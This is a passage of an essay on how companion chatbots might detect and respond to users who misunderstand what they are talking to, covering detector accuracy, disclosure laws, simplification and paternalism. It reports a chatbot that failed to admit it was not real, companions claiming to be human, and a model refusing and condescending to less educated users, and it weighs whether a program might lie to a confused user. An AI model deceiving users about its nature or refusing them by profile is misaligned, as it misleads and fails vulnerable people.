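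| Group | People who lack capacity | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy older people (2.8%) | 280 | 238 | 972 | 42 | 20% |
| Medical inpatients (26%) | 2,600 | 2,210 | 740 | 390 | 75% |
| People with Alzheimer's disease (54%) | 5,400 | 4,590 | 460 | 810 | 91% |

The same detector flags 1,210 of the healthy older people and 2,950 of the inpatients. About one in five of the healthy people it flags lack capacity, compared with about three in four of the flagged inpatients. False alarms outnumber correct flags in the healthy group because the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of the 9,720 capable people, or 972, and correctly flags 85 percent of the 280 who lack capacity, or 238. For half the flags in that group to be correct, the specificity would have to rise from 90 to about 97.6 percent.

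Even the 20 percent may be optimistic, because people who live independently and lack capacity probably have milder problems than hospital patients, and milder cases are harder to detect.

These rates concern treatment decisions, and the share of chatbot users who misunderstand a chatbot could be quite different. In Ellis and colleagues' survey of hospital patients, 34 of 617 thought the chatbot was a real person. If a detector looked for that belief with the same accuracy, about a third of its flags would be correct. If it looked for anyone who was wrong or unsure about whether the chatbot was an unsupervised program, about 81 percent of its flags would be correct, because that group was six times as large. A developer therefore has to decide which mistake to look for before anyone can estimate how often the detector's flags would be correct.

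### Checking again in every conversation

A chatbot could run its detector on every conversation, whereas a hospital assesses a patient once or twice. If each check had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging a capable user, the chance of at least one false alarm after *n* conversations would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 65 percent after ten conversations and 96 percent after thirty, so daily checks would wrongly flag nearly every capable user within a month.

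The checks would not be independent. A man who writes short, ungrammatical messages because English is his third language will write them again tomorrow. If the results were completely dependent, the same tenth of capable users would trigger a false alarm every day and the rest never would. The share of capable users ever flagged would stay at 10 percent, but those users would repeatedly face the same suspicion.

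Acting only when two of three checks raise a flag would improve accuracy if the checks' errors were independent. Sensitivity would rise to 94 percent and false alarms would fall to 2.8 percent, so about 49 percent of flags among healthy older people would be correct instead of 20 percent. Nothing would be gained if the checks repeated the same errors, so running the same model three times on the same conversation would not help. The models in the Turkish study repeated nearly all their answers, including the wrong ones. Asking the user a question would be more useful than checking the same text again, because the reply is new evidence.

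Waiting also carries a risk, because capacity can change within a day. A rule that needs three conversations could miss a user who is delirious for only one evening. Thongbue Wongbandue's entire exchange with Billie was about a thousand words long, and there may have been no time for a third check after the invitation.

### How sure is sure enough

As with the cut-off scores on capacity interviews, the right threshold for acting on a detector's verdict depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Decision theory gives a simple rule, which is to act when the probability that the person lacks capacity is greater than

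cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose the response to a flag is to ask Arthur one polite question, and missing a real problem would be 19 times as bad as asking him needlessly. The threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent. Even among healthy older people, a flag from the imaginary detector means a 20 percent probability of a problem, which is enough reason to ask. If the response is instead to close his account, and closing a capable man's account would be four times as bad as missing a problem, the threshold is 80 percent. Even a flag on a hospital ward, which means a 75 percent probability, is below that.

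Nobody has measured how bad these errors are, and people will disagree about it. The rule is still useful because any threshold implies how bad one error is relative to the other. Aydogan and colleagues proposed that boards strongly consider full guardianship at a probability of 70 percent or more, and look more closely at cases between 25 and 69 percent. By the formula, a 70 percent threshold is right if wrongly recommending guardianship is about 2.3 times as bad as failing to recommend it for someone who needs it. Many people would put that ratio much higher. The 25 percent threshold for a closer look is right if a missed case is three times as bad as an unnecessary review, which seems easier to defend.

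Doctors already follow something like this rule. Barstow and colleagues require clear and convincing evidence before a doctor restricts a patient's autonomy, and advise deciding in the patient's favour if doubt remains after a full assessment. They require much less evidence before a doctor starts looking into a patient's capacity. By the same logic, a machine verdict could justify starting an inquiry even if it is far too inaccurate to settle whether the user has capacity.

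### The dispute over AI in formal assessments

Whether professionals should use AI even to help with capacity assessments is controversial. Four American psychiatrists make the best case in favour in *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity* (MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues, 2023). Their argument starts from the weaknesses of human assessment. Doctors' personal values influence their judgements, and doctors request capacity assessments disproportionately often for patients from racial minorities. Doctors also overestimate how well patients, especially Black patients, understand medical information. A patient may therefore seem to lack capacity only because the doctor's explanation was too hard to follow.

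MacIntyre and colleagues want AI to support the assessor, not to decide capacity itself. It would sort cases by risk, point out possible bias, and suggest whether a patient's difficulty is more likely to come from missing knowledge or from cognitive impairment, so that the assessor can choose suitable questions. They argue that because people assess capacity badly, an AI tool has to meet a lower standard than it would in reading chest X-rays.

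That argument is weaker than it looks because, as MacIntyre and colleagues acknowledge, there is no agreed gold standard for capacity, so it is hard to show that a tool has cleared even a low bar. The tool would also be trained on the same biased assessments. MacIntyre and colleagues warn that a model may conceal this bias as well as repeat it, citing research in which AI could identify patients' race from medical images when experts often could not. They also found no established way to ask patients for consent to AI involvement, and no clear answer to who is responsible when a doctor and a program disagree.

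The strongest objection comes from England, in 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026), which is edited by specialists in mental capacity law. The report accepts that AI may transcribe interviews, but calls any reliance on it to complete assessments of capacity or best interests "profoundly problematic", even if a person checks the result. It also warns that AI-assisted evidence, such as the form that gives the Court of Protection an assessor's opinion on capacity, carries significant legal risks until the courts have ruled on it, especially if the assessor doesn't disclose the use of AI.

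Their main evidence is a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, of AI tools that transcribe and summarise social workers' conversations. One social worker told the researchers that a summary had reported suicidal thoughts when the client had never mentioned any. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that the researchers consulted 39 people in 17 local authorities, and that some errors had reached official files. In one example, a child's file contained wrong names or irrelevant talk about a cat. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, the institute's Imogen Parker (2026) says that some social workers spent a few minutes on checking and others spent hours.

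Interviews like these show that serious errors happen but not how often. Parker accepts that the tools, used responsibly, might produce records at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes, and most interviewees were enthusiastic about the time they saved. The study also doesn't directly measure whether AI reaches good verdicts on capacity, because the tool that invented suicidal thoughts was only meant to record what people had said. If anything, this suggests that the editors treat too many uses as safe, unless by "transcription" they mean a word-for-word record and not a summary.

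In practice that line is already blurred. One such tool, Magic Notes, records a visit and arranges the information under a template's headings. *AI note-taking*, a favourable account by the social worker Ken-Akparanta, lists a Mental Capacity Assessment among the templates. Sorting a person's remarks under these headings is part of judging whether the person can weigh information, even if the software gives no verdict. Ken-Akparanta also passes on colleagues' complaints that the tool sometimes records things nobody said. It once recorded that a client had no debts when the client had clearly described money troubles, a mistake that could badly mislead anyone assessing capacity to manage finances.

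*Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026), a policy of the English council Cheshire West and Chester, forbids staff to let AI make decisions about a person's care and requires them to review everything it produces. It also says that the council may extend its use of the AI tool Magic Notes to assessments under the Mental Capacity Act, and that no statutory guidance covers AI in adult social care. Requiring review is sensible, but a reviewer who wasn't at the visit, or has forgotten it, can't tell an invented remark from a real one without checking the recording. The council's system deletes recordings after 90 days, and staff are encouraged to delete them sooner.

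Both sides reject automatic verdicts, so they mostly disagree about whether a program should influence who gets a proper assessment. Among 10,000 medical inpatients, doctors with the accuracy that Sessums and colleagues found would recognise about 1,090 of the 2,600 who lacked capacity. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.85 would flag 2,210 of them, but would also raise about 350 more false alarms than the doctors. If each flag led to a careful interview, many patients would benefit. No such detector exists yet, and the emergency-department model from Boston identified only 28 percent of the patients labelled as lacking capacity.

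MacIntyre and colleagues, however, expect the greatest benefit from preventing unnecessary assessments. Their program would warn a psychiatrist that in most similar cases the assessment had made no difference to the patient's care. This could spare some patients a humiliating interview, and needless requests fall mostly on minorities and people with little social support. But doctors already miss more than half of the patients who lack capacity, and a program that discouraged assessments could lead them to miss more. It would be safer to let a flag prompt an assessment but never let a missing flag prevent one. That policy requires a trained person to do the assessment, and a companion app that flagged Arthur might not have one available.

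## What a system can do when understanding is in doubt

A companion app that flags a user as confused has to respond even if it has no trained assessor to call on. The responses below run roughly from least to most intrusive. The examples use Arthur, who expects Rosie to visit on Sunday. The last column gives the downside for a user whom the app wrongly flagged as confused.

| Response | What it might look like | Cost to a user wrongly flagged |
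|---|---|---|
| Answer truthfully when asked | "No, I'm a computer program." | Almost none, unless he was writing a story |
| Repeat that it is an AI | "Reminder: nobody is typing these messages." | An interruption, which may hurt if he is lonely |
| Simplify | Short explanations without jargon | Less detail, and a feeling that the program is talking down to him |
| Ask a checking question | "What do you expect to happen on Sunday?" | Half a minute and some embarrassment |
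| Stop role-play | The program drops Rosie's voice | He loses a character he chose and may have paid for |
| Suggest a trusted person | "Could you ask your sister about this?" | A hint that he can't manage alone |
| Restrict features | No payments or romantic chat | He loses something he wanted until he can get the decision reversed |
| Alert someone | A message to his daughter | She learns about his private conversations, and nobody can undo that |

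The order is approximate, since a man who talks to Rosie every night might mind losing her voice more than losing the ability to send payments. But responses further down the table generally need better evidence.

### Answering truthfully when asked

A system can truthfully answer "Are you a robot?" without judging whether the user understands what it is. It only has to recognise the question, which was once surprisingly difficult. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) contains more than 2,500 ways of asking it and a similar number of remarks that look like the question but need a different reply, such as "Do you know about robotics?" The best classifier in the paper correctly labelled 95.5 percent of the main test set and 89.5 percent of 370 newly collected remarks. Its errors included "please tell me you are a person", which a worried user might type.

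In January 2021 they also asked two voice assistants 100 versions of the question. Amazon's Alexa confirmed that it was not human in 15 cases, and Google Assistant in 35. Blender, a research chatbot, did so in 8 cases, which rose to 43 when the researchers gave it a persona specifying that it was not a person. Current models recognise the question far more reliably, so the answer now depends mostly on the developer's instructions. When Thongbue Wongbandue asked in 2025 whether Billie was real, the chatbot almost certainly recognised the question but failed to answer it correctly.

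Saying only "I'm an AI" may also leave out what the user needs to know. Gros and colleagues treat "do you have feelings?" as a separate question, because confirming that the system is not human doesn't answer it. When a man who has a cake ready for a Sunday visit asks "Are you real?", he is partly asking whether anyone will come. A better reply would be, "No. I'm a computer program. Nobody is typing, and nobody can come on Sunday."

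The main exception is fiction. Someone writing a spy story with a chatbot may have one character ask another whether she is human, and an explanation of language models would spoil the scene. The surrounding text usually makes it clear whether the question is sincere or part of the story. When it doesn't, spoiling the story does less harm than leaving a user mistaken about what they are talking to.

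### Whether people take in notices

A notice can reach people who never ask, but where it appears strongly affects whether they absorb it. When the communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network, 98 percent missed a clause in the terms that required them to hand over their first-born child.

People notice a disclosure they can't skip. In a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers, published by Xueming Luo and colleagues in 2019, chatbots made some of the sales calls. Telling customers at the start that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by about 80 percent, so many of them must have heard the disclosure, believed it and acted on it. The result also shows why a company might prefer a notice that is easy to miss.

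Repeating a notice makes it less effective. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues used brain scans and found that people's visual response to a computer security warning fell sharply the second time they saw it. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. None of these experiments was designed for people with memory problems, to whom a repeated notice might seem new every time.

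People also disagree about whether reminders help. New York requires one every three hours. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), the state legislator Alex Bores defends the rule by pointing to people who know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as a human. He thinks a reminder interrupts their attachment as it forms. In 2026 the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that such reminders could backfire, because someone who feels isolated may already know the chatbot is not human and could feel more alone when told again.

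Both predictions are about people who already know what they are talking to. Arthur knows too, so a banner every three hours would tell him nothing new. He needs to hear that nobody will come on Sunday, and the program would probably help him more by telling him so when he mentioned the cake. Such reminders would also be rare, which would spare most lonely users the repetition that worries Laestadius and Campos-Castillo.

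### What the law requires

These are the main rules in New York, California and the European Union as of December 2026.

| Rule | Applies from | What the company must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1702 | 5 November 2025 | Give a notice at the start and at least every three hours | None for obvious cases |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Give a notice that the chatbot is not human | A reasonable person would not be misled |
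| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI | The fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | 2 February 2025 | Not exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability in ways that cause significant harm | None for giving a notice |
| New York, Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | Not offer "unsafe" companion features, such as seeming human | Users whom the company has established are adults |

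New York's notice rule, published in New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), requires the operator to tell users clearly and conspicuously that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, but need not give the opening notice more than once a day. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives the rule's starting date. The rule does not require that users read or understand the notice, and it does not forbid the chatbot to contradict the notice afterwards.

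California's rule is narrower. Under ETO AGORA's *California SB 243* (2025), an operator must give notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human. A confused man of 76 is therefore not owed notice unless a reasonable person would share his confusion. According to *New Laws 2026*, three-hourly reminders are compulsory only for users the operator knows are minors. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reports that a law approved on 10 September 2026 amends the section containing the notice rule. As an ordinary California statute, it cannot take effect before January 2027.

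The EU rule also uses an imaginary reasonable person, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the exception strictly. A company must consider everyone likely to use the system, and expect less knowledge and attention if they include older people, people with disabilities or children. It can rely on the exception only if the average user in that group would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. A chatbot that only professional programmers can use would qualify, but a lifelike robotic pet would not. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* confirms that recent amendments postponed only parts of the rules on marking AI-generated content, so the chatbot rule is already in force.

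Under the guidelines, a company also can't rely solely on its terms and conditions, a statement that the system "uses LLMs", or a vague word such as "assistant" to give adequate notice. The hospital chatbot in Ellis and colleagues' survey used such a word.

One passage in the European Commission's guidelines comes close to requiring companies to look for misunderstanding. The Commission says that providers must ensure disclosure when a user asks about the system's nature, or when the conversation makes it reasonable to assume that the user is "likely to be misled or confused about the AI origin of the interaction". This would be hard to do without some way of recognising confusion. The guidelines also call for periodic reminders in riskier settings, including AI companions and systems that interact with older people, and for notices that help vulnerable users reach "full understanding".

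These duties still do not require that users understand. The guidelines are not binding, and their remedy for confusion is to tell the user again that he is dealing with an AI. They also cover only whether he knows this. Arthur calls Rosie an AI even though he buys her a cake, so a company could fully follow the passage on confusion without mentioning Sunday.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Commission points out that complying with Article 50's notice rules does not make a system lawful under Article 5. But Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require anyone to find out what users believe. A company might also argue that it can't have exploited a vulnerability it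 never looked for, though that argument is weaker because the ban covers effects as well as aims.

New York's newest law restricts what a chatbot may claim about itself. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the governor signed it on 28 October. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve unsafe features, beginning with output suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or experiences human emotions. Companion apps may not offer these features to any user until they establish that the user is not a minor, and the user's own claim to be an adult is not enough.

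Oddly, older people who prove their age lose this law's protection against false answers. If a companion told a 76-year-old man "I'm REAL" and the company had not checked his age, the company would be breaking the law. Once he had proved his age, the ban would no longer apply, though he would still get notices every three hours under section 1702.

### Simplifying without talking down

Simpler wording can easily become patronising. Researchers use "elderspeak" for the way some people talk to older adults, with pet names, a sing-song voice, exaggerated praise and "we" for "you", as in "Are we ready for our bath?" In 2009 Kristine Williams and colleagues analysed 80 recordings of staff caring for 20 nursing-home residents with dementia. The probability that a resident would resist care, for example by pushing the carer away, was 0.55 after elderspeak and 0.26 after normal talk. Staff may have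 used elderspeak partly because a resident was already getting upset, so it may not have caused the whole difference.

Some kinds of simplification help. In a 1999 experiment, Susan Kemper and Tamara Harden found that older adults understood instructions better when speakers used fewer subordinate clauses and explained their meaning more fully. Shorter sentences, slower speech and a higher pitch did not help. A chatbot could therefore leave out endearments such as "sweetheart", which would not make its meaning clearer, and tell Arthur, "Nobody will come on Sunday. I am a program on your phone, not a person, so I cannot travel to you."

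Language models can simplify their answers when told to. In *Emotional and Literacy Adaptation in Large Language Model–Based Medical Guidance*, Casino, Martínez-Ballesté and Batista (2026) gave four models the profile of an older American and asked which medical advice to follow for a better quality of life. They instructed each model to answer at three levels of literacy and five levels of emotional sensitivity. The replies nearly always matched the intended level of literacy, but matched the intended tone less well.

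The models were worse at recognising those levels when they rated their own replies afterwards, and often classified replies written at a low literacy level as normal. Casino and colleagues take this as a sign that models may fail to recognise users' needs. That is possible, but the models were judging how simple a reply was, not how much help its reader needed, and they never saw messages from a struggling patient. No patients read the replies either, so the study doesn't show whether the simpler versions were easier to understand.

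Two features of the study make it harder to apply to confused users. Its lowest level combines "very low literacy or cognitive capacity", although a retired professor with dementia and a healthy man who left school at ten may need different help. Replies also got longer as the intended emotional sensitivity rose, whereas a frightened user with poor comprehension would need a reply that was both more reassuring and shorter.

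More seriously, the user may get a worse answer. In 2024 Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara attached short descriptions of imaginary users to factual questions. The models they tested tended to answer less accurately when the description suggested little education or poor English. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11 percent of questions from less educated users whose first language was not English, compared with 3.6 percent when it had no description. Some of its refusals were condescending.

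Those models are old, and newer ones may have improved. But if a developer added a flag such as "this user may be confused" to the model's instructions, it would work much like one of those descriptions. A healthy woman flagged by mistake might get a vaguer answer about her tablets and never know why. Developers could test for this by asking the same medical questions with and without the flag and comparing the accuracy of the answers. They could also keep the flag from the model that writes medical answers and use it only to decide whether to ask the user a question.

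### Developers' rules and stepping out of character

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, a business may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Claude may give emotional support to people who rely on it, while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support. Claude should adjust its replies if there are signs that a user is a minor, but it should not assume a user's age from inconclusive evidence.

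OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has covered possible signs of delusion since an update in October 2025. The recommended response is to acknowledge the person's feelings without reinforcing the false belief. Under the same update, models should also support users' ties to other people, even when users see the model as a companion.

These rules are sensible, but they depend on the model detecting when a question is sincere or a belief is delusional. They also fit some users, such as Arthur, less well. He has drawn a wrong conclusion from a friendly message, but he isn't deluded in any medical sense or asking whether Rosie is an AI. The model would have to detect his kind of mistake too.

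Once the program has noticed that he may not understand, it can ask a question to check, and his answer gives it a chance to correct him. If he still expects a visitor, the program may have to stop playing Rosie. A correction in her voice is ambiguous, since characters in a story can also say that they are not real. A plain message that looks different from the rest of the chat and doesn't use her name would be clearer.

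Stopping role-play can hurt users who understood what they were interacting with. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and many users described the change in their companions as a loss, although most presumably knew that Replika was software. A brief interruption is much less drastic than a permanent change. The program could explain why it had stepped out of character and let the user return to the story after giving an answer that showed they understood.

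Suggesting that a user talk to a trusted person is less likely to sound judgemental if the suggestion is specific. "Perhaps you should talk to someone" sounds like a judgement on Arthur, whereas "Before you buy a ticket, ring your sister and ask what she thinks" is advice anyone might get before a long journey. This doesn't help a user who has no one to ring, who may also be the one most attached to Rosie. The program would need to suggest something else to him, such as a helpline staffed by people.

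### Restricting features and alerting someone

Age checking is the nearest existing model for restricting features. In January 2026 OpenAI began using signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active to predict whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. If the system predicts that they are, ChatGPT limits some kinds of content. Adults who are misclassified can prove their age with a selfie.

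A user can settle a dispute about age with a passport, but no document proves that someone understands a chatbot. A user who lost features because a system doubted his understanding would have to pass some kind of interview to get them back, and some users who understood would find the interview difficult.

Companies can avoid having to judge each user's understanding by protecting everybody. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that under California's SB 1119 an operator must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to all of them. A company could likewise apply some restrictions on companions to every user. If no companion offered a real street address as its own home, the company would not need to decide who might travel there. Hardly any user would lose anything of value, and nobody would have to prove their competence. Limits on romantic conversation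 or payments are harder to apply to everyone, because many capable adults want those features.

In *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health*, An, Yi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers and found that older adults worried about privacy, stigma, cost and becoming dependent on the technology, and wanted full control over it. Most of the studies predate current chatbots, and many participants were highly educated women. Still, a program that restricted people because they seemed confused would threaten the independence that many older people want technology to support.

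Alerting someone else goes further, because the user can't take the information back. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that SB 1119 will require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A minor usually has a parent with a legal right to be involved, but Arthur's age alone doesn't give his daughter that right. A cake is also a much less urgent danger than a suicide threat.

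Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, asked 80 older adults how comfortable they were with different uses of their personal data. Participants had spent three days talking to a voice assistant about their health and lives. Their average comfort, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.50 for letting the assistant use the data, 5.28 for sharing it with clinicians and 5.05 for sharing it with care partners, such as relatives. They were least comfortable with the use of their reminiscences, which averaged 4.59 across the three uses.

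The differences between recipients are small, and all the averages are above the middle of the scale, so most participants were not firmly against sharing. The researchers asked about sharing on the second day and about the assistant's own use on the third, which may explain part of the gap. The participants were also used to technology, had few cognitive problems, and were rating ordinary health information. They might give a much lower score to a message telling a man's daughter that he has been flirting with a program.

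Viranda and colleagues recommend separate permissions for the assistant, clinicians and care partners, which users can change later. A companion app could ask for such a permission when a user signs up. American stockbrokers must already make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact from each client, and they may delay a payment if they reasonably believe somebody is exploiting an older client. A contact Arthur had chosen himself would be less intrusive than a relative the company had found, and safer, since relatives are sometimes the ones taking the money.

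### Correcting false beliefs in dementia

So far, the aim has been to correct the user's mistake. Carers of people with dementia often doubt whether they should correct mistaken beliefs. A woman may forget that her husband died ten years ago and ask where he is. If her carer tells her the truth, she may grieve as though hearing it for the first time, and she may ask again an hour later. Some approaches to dementia care encourage staff to remind people of the facts, while others encourage them to respond to the feeling behind a mistaken belief.

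In their review of robots in dementia care, Wang and colleagues describe a ranking by the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser. Distraction and redirection are at the mild end, where a carer acknowledges the person's false belief or lets minor distortions stand. One carer went along with a person who took her for an office assistant. Deceptive claims come next, followed by outright lies that deliberately contradict the truth. Dresser accepts these only as a last resort, to protect the person from physical or psychological harm. The review also describes a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping.

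Other writers are more permissive. Some think that a lie meant to benefit the person can be more ethical than honesty, as when a carer encourages someone to get dressed by saying that their family is coming soon. Defenders of such deception generally say that it should respect the person's dignity, suit their cognitive abilities and take account of whether they might recover. This literature is limited because it mostly reflects the opinions of carers and researchers. A few studies have asked people with dementia for their views, but mainly after the event.

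Suppose a woman with dementia comes to believe that the program Rosie is her sister Joan, and the belief comforts her. A carer in the room might reasonably say nothing. One argument for letting the program do the same is that hearing the truth from it could hurt her just as much.

But the carer knows her, can see how she reacts and can stay with her afterwards. The program can only guess that she has dementia, so a policy of comforting lies would also deceive people who could have understood the truth. The carer also gains little from the mistake, whereas the company may earn more the longer she believes she is talking to Joan. The lie can also affect later decisions. If she believes that Rosie is Joan, she may trust Rosie's advice about her tablets or savings as she would trust her sister's.

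The milder responses in Dresser's ranking are easier to defend, because a program can distract someone without saying anything false. If the woman writes, "You remember our garden," the program could ask what grew there. If she asks, "Are you Joan?", it should tell her that it is a computer program and could then ask about Joan. It should also correct her unprompted if she is about to act on the belief that it is Joan, for instance by sending Joan money. If the truth distresses her every time, a person who knows her should decide whether she keeps using the program.

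European law already makes a similar distinction between the carer and the machine. Under Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, the company that provides an AI system has the duty to disclose. The maker of a lifelike AI robot cat therefore has to provide a notice, but the article doesn't cover what a nurse should say when a resident asks whether the cat is hungry.

The hardest case is one where a lie might keep someone safe. Suppose Arthur has heard the truth twice but doesn't believe it, and writes that he is leaving to catch a late train to Rosie's flat. A message in Rosie's voice saying "I'm away this weekend, don't come" might keep him at home. A carer who told a similar lie could plausibly call it a last resort. But the message would also confirm that Rosie exists and has a flat, and he might set out the following weekend instead. Before lying, the program could tell him again that there is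 no flat and contact the person he named when he signed up. If he had named nobody, the developers would have to decide whether the program should lie, knowing that he had already rejected the truth and that the lie might work only once.

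## Paternalism, discrimination and the right to take risks

Even a polite question interferes with a user a little. Asking Arthur, the imaginary user who thinks the chatbot Rosie will visit him, "What do you expect to happen on Sunday?" takes up his time and suggests that he may be confused. Paternalism means interfering with someone for their own good without their agreement. Many philosophers think it wrongs a competent adult, so anyone who wants chatbots to check users' understanding has to explain why a check is acceptable.

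### The unsafe bridge

The usual explanation starts from an example in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the official could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

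In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea into a general principle. Soft paternalism allows others to interfere with a dangerous choice that is substantially involuntary, for example because the person is mistaken about what he is doing. It also allows them to interfere long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism would let them override even an informed and voluntary choice. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism. On his view, someone who stops the man at the bridge to ask whether he knows it is unsafe respects his wishes, because nobody can respect a choice without knowing what the person thinks he is choosing.

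Beatrice Marchegiani applied similar reasoning to chatbots in an essay for a 2024 Oxford ethics prize, using two tests for whether a false belief undermines autonomy. The first is whether the belief stops people from doing what they mean to do, as when a traveller bound for Oxford boards the Cambridge train by mistake. The second, from medical law, is whether a reasonable person in that position would have wanted to know the truth. If a mother sends money to a fraudster posing as her child, her false belief undermines her autonomy on both tests. Marchegiani argues that the same is true of people who mistake a chatbot for a human.

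Marchegiani's main example is a customer who is polite to a help-desk program out of concern for a human employee's feelings. That customer has lost very little, and many people are polite to programs even when they know what they are talking to. The tests give a more convincing result for Thongbue Wongbandue, who set out to visit a woman who did not exist. They also work for Arthur. He calls Rosie an AI, but he bought a cake to share with a visitor when no visitor was coming.

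The bridge example justifies less than it may seem to. Mill's official grabs the man only because there is no time to warn him, whereas a chatbot can nearly always give a warning. Mill also thought that when danger is only possible, others should warn a person and then let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. So the example supports telling Arthur that nobody lives at Rosie's address and asking a question to check whether he has understood.

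If Arthur answers that he knows, and just wants to see the street where Rosie's stories are set, soft paternalism gives no reason to stop him. If he answers that Rosie will be waiting, his plan still rests on a mistake, and Feinberg's principle would allow the program to refuse to help him book the train. It would not allow the company to close his account or restrict his chats about football. The program should also stop refusing once he understands. If it repeats the check every morning, the interruption is no longer brief, and Arthur would be right to complain, as would a man whom an official stopped at every bridge in town.

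### The right to make unwise decisions

English law limits this kind of interference. Under section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, others must assume that an adult has capacity unless it is shown that he lacks it. They must not treat him as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision", or before they have taken all practicable steps to help him. The Act's explanatory notes suggest putting him in a comfortable environment or asking an expert to help him express his views. If he still can't decide, anything others do for him must be in his best interests, and they must consider less restrictive options.

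These principles arguably do not entitle a user to use a chatbot without being asked any questions, because the presumption of capacity only determines who has to prove what. According to *Determining mental capacity*, an article in the British Journal of Nursing, the burden is on a nurse who doubts a patient's capacity to show through an assessment that the patient cannot decide. A program could likewise ask Arthur about Sunday while presuming that he is capable, provided that he loses nothing by giving a vague answer or none. MacIntyre and colleagues warn doctors not to assume that a patient who refuses to take part in a capacity assessment lacks capacity, and a user who refuses to answer a chatbot's questions may likewise understand what he is interacting with.

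The principle about unwise decisions is a stricter limit. A widow might pay £40 a month for a companion app, talk to it for four hours every evening and give up her choir, yet be able to explain exactly what the app is. Her daughter may think this a sad way to live, but the widow is making an informed choice, and using a program to question her until she changed her mind would be hard paternalism. The company could still have a duty not to design the app to keep her talking, and it could meet that duty without judging what she understands.

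Courts have also asked what continuous monitoring achieves. In *Re AA*, the local authority wanted a ruling that the young autistic man lacked capacity to use the internet, but the judge found that he had it. The case also concerned daily checks of his devices by staff where he lived. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection judge reaches different conclusion to psychiatrist* reports that the judge rejected the checks even on the assumption that he lacked capacity. They produced no useful evidence, did not protect him, and went against his wishes in a way that made him at least uneasy. A company that wants to monitor every conversation for signs of confusion should have to explain why its monitoring would do better.

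### The UN committee's objection

The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the UN body that monitors the disability convention, goes much further in *General comment No. 1* (2014). The committee distinguishes mental capacity, meaning a person's decision-making skills, from legal capacity, meaning the ability to hold rights and exercise them, for instance by signing a contract. It holds that everyone has legal capacity and that poor decision-making skills never justify taking it away.

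The committee therefore rejects three grounds for removing legal capacity: a diagnosis, a decision that others think harmful, and failure on a functional test. Functional tests, such as the English one, check whether a person can understand and weigh the relevant information. The committee objects that authorities apply these tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that assessors presume they can accurately judge the inner workings of a mind, then deny a basic right to anyone who fails.

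The committee wants supported decision-making to replace decisions by guardians. Supporters help a person make their own decisions, and must follow the person's will and preferences rather than their own view of the person's best interests. They must also respect the person's right to take risks and make mistakes, and the person can refuse their help.

Defenders of functional tests accept that these tests restrict disabled people more often than others, but argue that the difference is justified. Suppose two patients refuse a drug that could save their lives. One understands what refusing means, and the other cannot understand it even with help. Honouring both refusals would not respect the second patient's autonomy, and she might die as a result. Stavert notes in *Capacity and incapacity* that supporters also argue that capacity tests put physical and mental health care on the same footing.

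The committee also argues that mental capacity is not objective, because it depends on social and political context. Defenders reply that unemployment also depends on social and political context, yet the difference between high and low unemployment is objective. They admit that some people's capacity is hard to judge, but say the presumption of capacity protects those people. They also point out that the committee's reading of the convention does not bind governments, and that the convention never mentions abolishing substitute decision-making.

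Scholten and Gather (2017), in *Adverse consequences of article 12*, argue that the committee's approach would harm the people it is meant to protect. They predict six bad effects. If doctors had to honour every refusal made during a severe psychosis, patients' well-being and their ability to live by their own values could suffer. Supporters could more easily pass off their own wishes as the patient's, and the patient would bear full responsibility for a decision that others had shaped. Without capacity tests, nobody would have a clear way to tell who needed support. Instructions written in advance would lose their force whenever they conflicted with what the patient wanted now, which is when they are most useful.

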